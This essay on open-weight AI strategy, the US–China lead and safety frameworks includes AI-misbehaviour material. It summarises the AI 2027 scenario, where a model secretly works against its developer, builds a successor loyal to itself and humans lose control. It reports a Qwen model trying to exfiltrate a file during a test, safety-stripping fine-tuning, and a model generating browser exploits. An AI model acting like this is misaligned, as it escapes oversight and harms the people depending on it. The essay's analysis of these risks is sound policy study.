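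## Open weights as a follower's strategy and as an answer to China, 2023 to 2026

Google and Anthropic responded to ChatGPT with their own chatbots. Meta, which was further behind, released its model weights for free. It did more than any other company to make capable open-weight models common, until Chinese developers overtook it around 2025. Since then, American policy on open weights has mostly been a response to China.

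Releasing a model's weights for free helps a follower by forcing down the leader's prices. Suppose the leader charges $10 for work that costs $2 in computing, and a follower releases a free model that can do four fifths of that work. Any company with suitable computers can now offer the free model for a little over $2, so the leader can charge $10 only for the remaining fifth. The follower loses little revenue, because few customers would have paid much for a second-best model. Outside programmers can also improve the model and build products around it. The follower has no lead to give up, although the release also helps developers further behind.

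Releasing open weights has limits as a follower's strategy. The work that only the leader can do may be the most valuable, and Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as perpetually catching up because closed models keep making new tasks possible. A follower that gives its model away also needs another way to pay for training the next one.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta, which made its money from advertising, offered the first Llama model to researchers who applied in February 2023. Within about a week, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. The leak helped the company, because programmers quickly got Llama running on laptops and found cheap ways to adapt it. A Google engineer wrote in a memo that leaked in May that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

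Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis later compared models on four tests, scoring each against the best result of its era. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the original ChatGPT model, scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9. Meta's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so its largest competitors couldn't use the model freely.

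In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, why the company released Llama's weights. He wrote that Meta, unlike closed developers, didn't make its money selling access to models, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. He also expected AI to remain so competitive that giving away one model wouldn't give away much of an advantage, an argument that a developer a year ahead of everyone else could not have made.

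In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued against proposals that American developers keep their weights closed so that China couldn't use them. He thought this would fail because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. He argued that if all models were closed, a few big companies and hostile governments would have the best AI, while start-ups and universities would go without.

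This argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. A thief has good reasons to keep a stolen model private, whereas a release also gives it to criminals and governments that could never have stolen it. If models are easy to steal, developers could also respond by improving security. The argument is strongest for a model that China could soon build anyway, and Llama 3.1, which Meta released with the letter, was probably one. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open model that SemiAnalysis scores about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

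Zuckerberg's safety case resembled Altman's in 2015, except that Zuckerberg relied on governments and large institutions to check bad actors, because these institutions have more computing power. This argument holds only if defence is about as easy as attack.

Meta began to retreat from open weights in 2025. Llama 4 disappointed developers that April, and Meta never released its largest version. In July, after hiring an expensive new team to build superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which the research group Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, scored 157.7, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released the same month as Muse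 Spark, scored 151.6.

Meta closed its best model once it had one worth selling, as you would expect from a company that had released weights because it was behind. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Zuckerberg announced the change eight months earlier, when Meta was doing badly. But he was already spending huge sums to reach the frontier, and may have chosen a policy for the position he expected Meta to hold. Safety may also have mattered, since he had told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities made that irresponsible.

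### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, which is financed by a Chinese hedge fund, released the weights of R1, a *reasoning model* that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach the previous September with o1, but hid the model's raw reasoning and most details of its training. DeepSeek published a paper explaining that it had trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a well-known American mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2 per cent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

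Investors panicked, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history. DeepSeek's widely reported cost of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. It left out the company's chips, staff and earlier experiments.

R1 also undermined the common belief that China was well behind the United States in AI. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. By December, before R1 came out, he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in six months, but most people noticed only in January.

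The gap had changed less than beliefs about it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long before each open release a closed model had reached the same score. R1 was 130 days behind, which dates the matching score to the day OpenAI released a preview of o1. Llama 3.1, released by an American company six months before R1, had been only 71 days behind but had not caused similar alarm. R1 looks more impressive by other measures. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1's release.

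DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a follower's reasons for openness in a Chinese interview in July 2024. He said that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He also thought publishing earned respect and helped attract talent. OpenAI's founders had used openness to recruit in much the same way when Google was ahead.

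### OpenAI and Washington change course

Altman responded within two weeks, while answering questions on Reddit on 31 January. He made his remark about the wrong side of history there, and wrote that OpenAI needed a different strategy on open models. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that this wasn't the company's highest priority. In the same session he said OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years.

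The American government was also moving toward support for open models. In July 2024 an agency of the Biden administration had advised monitoring open-weight models without restricting them. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 actively supported them. It said they had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards, and it called for leading open models "founded on American values". The plan left release decisions to developers. It proposed to give start-ups and academics easier access to computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

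Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman told CNBC that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this prospect "loomed large" in the decision.

OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests. Anyone can retrain an open model, so testing it only as its makers built it reveals little about how it could be misused. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, a method they called *malicious fine-tuning*. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biological tasks, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. Compared with existing open models,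 including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology.

This was a much better test than any OpenAI had run for GPT-2, but it couldn't account for the better tools and training methods attackers will have in later years, when the weights will still be available. OpenAI also compared the model with other open models, so the release depended partly on what Chinese developers had already published. If every developer reasons this way, each release that goes slightly further than the others becomes the standard for the next one.

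OpenAI gave up very little of its lead by releasing gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later and kept closed, scored 150.0. Alibaba had released an open model eleven days before gpt-oss that scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but gpt-oss probably didn't give America the best open model. The release showed that a leader can also use the follower's strategy, by giving away a model well behind its best one and taking users from other free models.

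### How far behind are open models now?

Raschka's estimate for 3 December 2026 uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest among open models at 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which an earlier Claude model had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model available to the public scored 368.

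In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the scores of closed models released in March and April, while the strongest closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a somewhat smaller gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using an older Z.ai model and its own tests, which included simulated attacks on company networks.

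| Source | Ability | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American model) |

These figures differ partly because they measure different abilities and use different tests. A model can be three months behind overall but six months behind at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

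The measured gap depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI made its cybersecurity estimate before those weights were public, so the estimate may already be too high. Some of Epoch's scores also rest on only a few tests.

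Unreleased models distort all these estimates. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, tests it until June and then releases it. A follower that matches it in August looks two months behind but is actually seven months behind. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public did, so anyone comparing released models in early 2023 would have badly underestimated its lead. If a leader holds its models back for longer because it has become more careful, its lead will seem to shrink even if nothing else has changed. Followers can hold models back too, though in Kimi's case the known delay was short. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot offered the model through its API on 23 October, twelve days before the promised release date for the weights.

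Withholding a model might also slow the followers. Chinese developers seem to have learned a good deal from the outputs of public American models. *America First*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that American companies could therefore slow AI progress in both countries by pacing their releases. If so, today's gap is a poor guide to what would happen after the leaders stopped releasing models.

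### Dependence on China, or weights that nobody can recall

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone can get similar abilities for free. It therefore matters whether the gap is three months or seven. Seeing the gap this way also explains why people who accept the same numbers disagree about whether America should release more open models.

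The argument for doing so starts from price. AISI estimates that one long run of its network attack test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Many companies will choose a cheap model if it is good enough, and most good cheap models are Chinese. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but its figures come from Hugging Face, the American site that hosts the files.

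The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committee's Republican chairman and his counterpart at the Homeland Security Committee published it on 20 November. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought that replacing one of them could take six months. In the full text (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen compare this dependence with that on Huawei equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They want an American open-weight initiative and, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI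 draws rebuke* (2026), a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill to promote American open models was already advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contract with them. A developer can't switch off or raise the price of a copy that somebody else is running, so a customer risks losing only future versions. Hidden behaviour is a better reason to worry. In October the Canadian company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

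Opponents of open weights object to releasing dangerous abilities at all, whoever trained the model. As AISI points out, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the means to detect misuse or fix a safeguard. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much, because others can train the refusals away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. In October Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

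The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The chairmen conclude that nobody can assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos, so the two may not be quite equal, but even a six-month lag is not very reassuring if defenders need longer than that.

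Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks people exaggerated the danger. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had escaped in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little visible harm. Even with a working attack on Firefox, an attacker must still get people to visit a malicious website. By 30 October, after a wave of serious software flaws, Lambert still stood by most of this, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Some harm had already occurred. The chairmen describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. It is harder to say whether the attacker would have failed without it.

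Much of this disagreement goes away if America releases open models no more dangerous than the best Chinese ones. Ergo is three months behind Kimi, so its weights probably give criminals little that they lacked, and they give companies an alternative to Qwen. An American model better than anything already free is a harder case. The chairmen warn that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model, and the same would be true of the American models they want. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but the Chinese models would stay online.

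### Chinese developers close some of their best models

Some Chinese developers may be losing interest in openness. On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier flagships, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. Alibaba has been inconsistent. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within about a week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026).

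A simple explanation for why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max is that it now has a product good enough to sell and a cloud business to sell it through. Meta likewise had a product good enough to sell when it closed Muse Spark, though it had no cloud business. Alibaba can't have been protecting a large lead, because Qwen4-Max doesn't lead the world and scored well below Kimi on one prominent coding test. The House chairmen also report that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

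The Chinese government might decide for everyone whether China's best models stay open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July, from unnamed sources, that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos. Any such limits did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi, the best open model, in November.

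If the strongest Chinese models do become closed, American companies will keep the copies they have but will need another source for better ones. That would strengthen the commercial case for American open models and weaken the safety case for releasing them. Developers could no longer argue that an equally capable Chinese model had already made the danger public, and a programme meant to catch up with China's open models would alone determine how capable open models become.

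## A national lead as time for safety work, and the security to keep it, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 several influential people have argued that the United States should use part of its lead over China in AI as time for safety work. If they are right, measures that protect the lead, such as securing data centres and limiting chip sales, also help safety.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and start an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of models quickly builds a better one. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the greatest danger is two rivals going through this explosion side by side, each too afraid of the other to stop. America could use part of a healthy lead to delay for six months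 during the explosion and check that it could trust the new systems, or to move a large share of its computers from capabilities to safety research. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

He considered an early treaty fanciful, because being a few months ahead might decide everything and each side would be tempted to break out. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. (The model of such deals by Stafford and Trager gives some reason for doubt here, since a dominant leader in it has too little to gain from sharing.)

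Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if America were two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months" making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, America would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate. Competition among American companies is easier to manage, he said, because one law can bind them all, whereas nobody can pass a law that binds both America and China. America can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding China back, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He therefore favoured export controls on chips, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

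In May 2026, Anthropic turned this idea into a policy programme with *2028* (2026), which calls for measures that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also wants a lead so that the Chinese Communist Party can't use the best AI for repression and military advantage.

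### Six months out of twenty-four

Amodei's six months is a quarter of a 24-month lead, half of a 12-month lead and twice a three-month lead. Recent estimates put the best Chinese open models three to seven months behind American ones, so a six-month pause today could use up the whole lead, unless unreleased American models extend it considerably. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years isn't feasible, so his 24-month example is the best case.

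A country could instead use a fixed share of whatever lead it has for safety work. If that share were a quarter, a 12-month lead would allow three months of work, and a three-month lead would allow about three weeks. Three weeks may be long enough to repeat some tests, but probably not to rebuild a model that failed them.

Anything that makes the follower faster shortens the lead. The table shows how far ahead or behind the leader is after it pauses for six months while the follower keeps working. The speeds are invented for illustration.

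| Lead before the pause | Follower at its usual speed | Follower catches up 1.5 times as fast through distillation | AI makes the follower's research 4 times as fast | Follower steals the model at the start and needs 2 months to build on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 10 months ahead | Level | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 3 months behind | 4 months behind |
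| 3 months | 3 months behind | 4 months behind | About 5 months behind | 4 months behind |

Distillation helps a follower catch up but not overtake, so in the table the follower returns to its usual speed once it has caught up. Distillation also works only on models whose outputs the follower can see, so a leader that kept its newest model private during the pause would lose less of its lead.

After a theft, the size of the original lead makes no difference, because the thief starts from the leader's model. The two-month figure may be too short. Amodei thought running a stolen model would be fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one would be much harder, because its makers had optimised it for their own computers. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because it could do much of the work of developing the next model for the thief.

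Faster research can also make the leader less willing to pause. Suppose a leader is 24 months ahead and only it has AI that quadruples the speed of research. In six months it could do two years' worth of ordinary work while the follower did six months' worth, which would widen the lead to 42 months. If it paused for those six months, its lead would shrink to 18 months, 24 fewer than if it had continued. Amodei suggests in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help make smarter ones. That would make a wide lead more valuable, but the leader would give up more of it with each month it paused. It would also get more safety work done each month if its AI were as good at safety research as at everything else.

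### Guarding weights and methods

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a widely used scale for the security of model weights. Its five levels describe the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
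| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the leading companies were far below the top of this scale. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he notes that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, rated itself at the lowest level of its own similar scale. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights if that were its first priority. Stopping it would require data centres with no outside connections, military-style guards, strict vetting, and approval from several people before any code ran. Some of this takes years to build, so a company has to start long before it has a model that needs this much protection. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years,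 according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders.

Protecting a lead with strong security also shortens it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that state-proof security would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Aschenbrenner's example is a 10 per cent slowdown, which over two years would be a delay of about 2.4 months. That delay is easier to justify for a country that could otherwise lose a 24-month lead to one theft than for a company whose nearest competitor is also American. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines two American companies only a month behind the leader, which would lose its place in ten months if it slowed down by 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons and wants every American laboratory to accept the same restrictions.

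In 2024 Aschenbrenner was more worried about the theft of algorithms than of weights. Stealing GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI made it would have helped China very little, but a training method improves every later model. He estimated that America's unpublished methods could soon be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power, whereas chip controls raised Chinese costs perhaps threefold. Methods are harder to keep secret than weights because an employee can explain one in a conversation. He still thought secrecy was possible, since trading firms keep similar secrets and only dozens of people need the details of each breakthrough. He cited the American secrecy about carbon in 1940 as a precedent, though that secret mattered so much because of a German mistake.

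### Distillation and chips

Limits on distillation protect what a model reveals through its answers. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Developers can look for such accounts, and some make copying harder by hiding their models' raw reasoning. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. It also wants companies to get help sharing evidence with each other and the government. A developer that sells access to its model to the public cannot stop distillation completely, because the outputs are what customers pay for.

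Chip controls protect America's advantage in computing power, which a rival needs whether it invents, copies or steals. The first controls, in 2022, limited a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made a version of its chip for China with slower connections, but developers still found ways to train models on it. The government banned that version in 2023. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Exporters must meet conditions, including listing any intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

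Remote users matter because a company can train a model on chips it does not own. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the law covered sales but not remote access. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), told exporters that they also need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Quartz (2026) dates that requirement to November 2023. The requirement applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them from another company.

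The House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, according to Introl. Amodei had been less worried about rented chips in 2025. He told ChinaTalk that a government can cut off access to them at once, whereas chips inside China can train one model after another. But he pointed out that customers keep any model they have already trained, and he wanted large-scale renting stopped eventually.

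Losing rented chips could slow a Chinese developer a lot. If it worked at half speed, a six-month American lead would become a 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's range. But halving the developer's chips would not necessarily halve its progress, and it might find other chips.

The value of these measures depends to different degrees on who is ahead. If China had an equally good model, it would gain little from stealing an American one beyond a few unfamiliar methods, and it would gain even less if it were ahead. Chip controls would still be useful to America, because they affect how fast China can build its next model. Good security would still be worth having against other thieves, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner adds that secure data centres are the first defence against an AI system that its makers can't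 control.

### Theft and a shrinking lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which a leader loses most of its lead just before it needs it. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who criticised OpenAI's plan for openness in 2015, rewrote the text. The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

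In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is using Agent-2 by January 2027, a model that it trains almost continuously and keeps private. Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain's security has reached level 3 (SL3), which isn't enough to stop a state from stealing the model. In February, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The theft brings China level only briefly, because DeepCent has too few chips to use Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain does, and its research moves at half the speed of OpenBrain's. By August, DeepCent is two months behind.

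In September OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to shut Agent-4 down and build something more transparent, while others argue that a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor loyal to itself. DeepCent falls three months behind. China, now also afraid of its own AI, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Humans then permanently lose control.

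In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to an older design whose reasoning people can read. This takes a few months, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers because the government has shut down its American competitors' projects and sold it most of their chips, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. By February 2028 it is ahead again, with a model its researchers have good reason to trust. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but has no time to spare and settles for a quick fix.

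In *AI 2027*, the slowdown works because OpenBrain has spare chips to use after its lead of some months runs out. A country with five times its rival's computing power could also give half of it to safety research and still have two and a half times its rival's total for everything else. Anthropic cites an estimate that America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. In reality, several competing companies own America's chips, and in *AI 2027* it takes something close to nationalisation to bring them together.

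The story can't show that events would go this way. Its writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments, and they now expect the most dramatic steps to come later than 2027. They don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. But the story follows the incentives well at each size of lead. When OpenBrain is two months ahead, its leaders think the rival is too close for them to stop. In the race ending, they keep going with a three-month lead because they are winning.

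### Would a leader spend its lead?

A lead gives a country the option of slowing down, but the weak step in the argument is assuming that someone in charge will want to.

On 21 May 2026, a week after Anthropic published its paper, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports that he said America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The postponed order was modest. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that it would have set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. Trump later signed an order with voluntary evaluation and early access, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

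Trump treated America's lead itself as the reason to avoid rules, which is still a problem for Amodei's plan. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI laws were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he expected a wide lead to remove this objection. He could reply that he had in mind a lead of two years, not several months, and that politicians might relax if the lead were longer. That is possible, but neither he nor Aschenbrenner says how large the lead must be before America has to start using it for safety work.

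Anthropic's paper has the same gap. In its good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which is hard to reconcile with a long pause. Anthropic expects the lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it doesn't set aside any of that time for safety work. It also rejects the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. If so, the leader never reaches a point where it can safely give up some months of its lead.

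The historical record is mixed. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after its leaders learned that Germany was far behind. Google held back its chatbot while it thought nobody else was about to launch one, then hurried after ChatGPT appeared. This behavior is consistent with the argument, but waiting also suited Google's business. Anthropic probably gave up more by keeping Claude private in 2022, although its research continued without delay.

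A national lead is also shared by several companies, and none of them can use it alone. Fortune (2026) reports that experts think a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. If the leading American company is 24 months ahead of China but one month ahead of another American company, it can pause for only a month before it falls behind. The government would have to stop all of them together, so the decision would rest with politicians, who may value the lead for military or economic reasons. The plan to use the lead for safety would be more believable if a law were passed in advance, for example one that halted every leading developer for a fixed period if a model failed a specified test. Without something like it, the lead may not be used for safety work at all.

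### Do controls speed China up?

Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates more demand for Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Amodei partly accepts this. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. His reply therefore depends on powerful AI arriving before Huawei catches up. If it takes until 2040, export controls may have helped to create a supplier that America can't restrict.

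Anthropic is less willing to concede the point. It notes that China was already spending heavily on its own chips before the controls began, and cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If the forecast is right, the gap in chips is widening despite China's efforts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, because they weaken companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude.

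Another version of the objection is that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek seemed to. Amodei replies that DeepSeek's low training cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, since the cost of reaching a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek also reportedly had around 50,000 advanced chips, so it wasn't especially short of them. Anthropic adds that researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

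Aschenbrenner had less faith in chip controls. In 2024 he thought China could probably make good enough chips at two or three times the cost and build power stations much faster than America, which is partly why he cared so much about keeping algorithms secret. Huawei's output suggests that he underestimated how hard the chips would be to make. But Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, so he was right that China could remain competitive. Some critics object to the whole approach. *Against Aschenbrenner*, for example, argues that describing AI as a national security contest helps create one.

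### What secrecy hides

Secrecy can also hide dangers from people who might have acted on them. In *AI 2027*, only OpenBrain's inner circle, a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it doesn't count internal use as deployment, so the British learn nothing. OpenBrain also uses new security clearances to remove employees who worry about safety, because managers fear they will talk to the press. The public first hears of Agent-4 from a leaked memo.

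A developer could avoid much of this by guarding its methods and weights while sharing its test results with outsiders. Inspectors can report that a model deceives its makers without knowing how it was trained. Amodei also said that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which Anthropic can publish without revealing how it makes Claude more capable. But publishing test results can create security risks. If a developer reports that a new model is excellent at hacking, the public learns of the danger, and foreign spies learn that the model is worth stealing. A company under strict security rules will be tempted to withhold any result it isn't sure is safe to publish.

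Kokotajlo's group has since moved further towards openness. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent and by spreading power across more companies and countries. Aschenbrenner wanted almost the opposite, a secretive American project far ahead of everyone else. A government that wanted both his security and Kokotajlo's transparency would have to give outside inspectors access to the models while keeping the weights and training methods secret. It would also have to let those inspectors publish bad news about the country's lead.

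## Clauses that change a safety policy according to rivals, 2023 to 2026

A company's promise to use a lead for safety is easier to believe if the company writes it down before it has the lead. Several developers include rules about rivals in their *safety frameworks*, the published policies that tie safeguards to how dangerous their models are. Under a typical framework, once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must make it hard to steal or trick into helping. A *competitor clause* changes such duties according to what rivals do or how far ahead they are.

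Most clauses about competitors let a developer loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also had a clause under which it should slow down when it is ahead.

### Anthropic's first two versions

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, with one narrow exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the exception in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. The exception would not have covered an ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards. Anthropic would consult governments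 first and make its case publicly as far as it could.

The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider. It appears in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote sets no standard of evidence, and one developer without equivalent safeguards would be enough to trigger the exception.

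### Version 3 reverses the default

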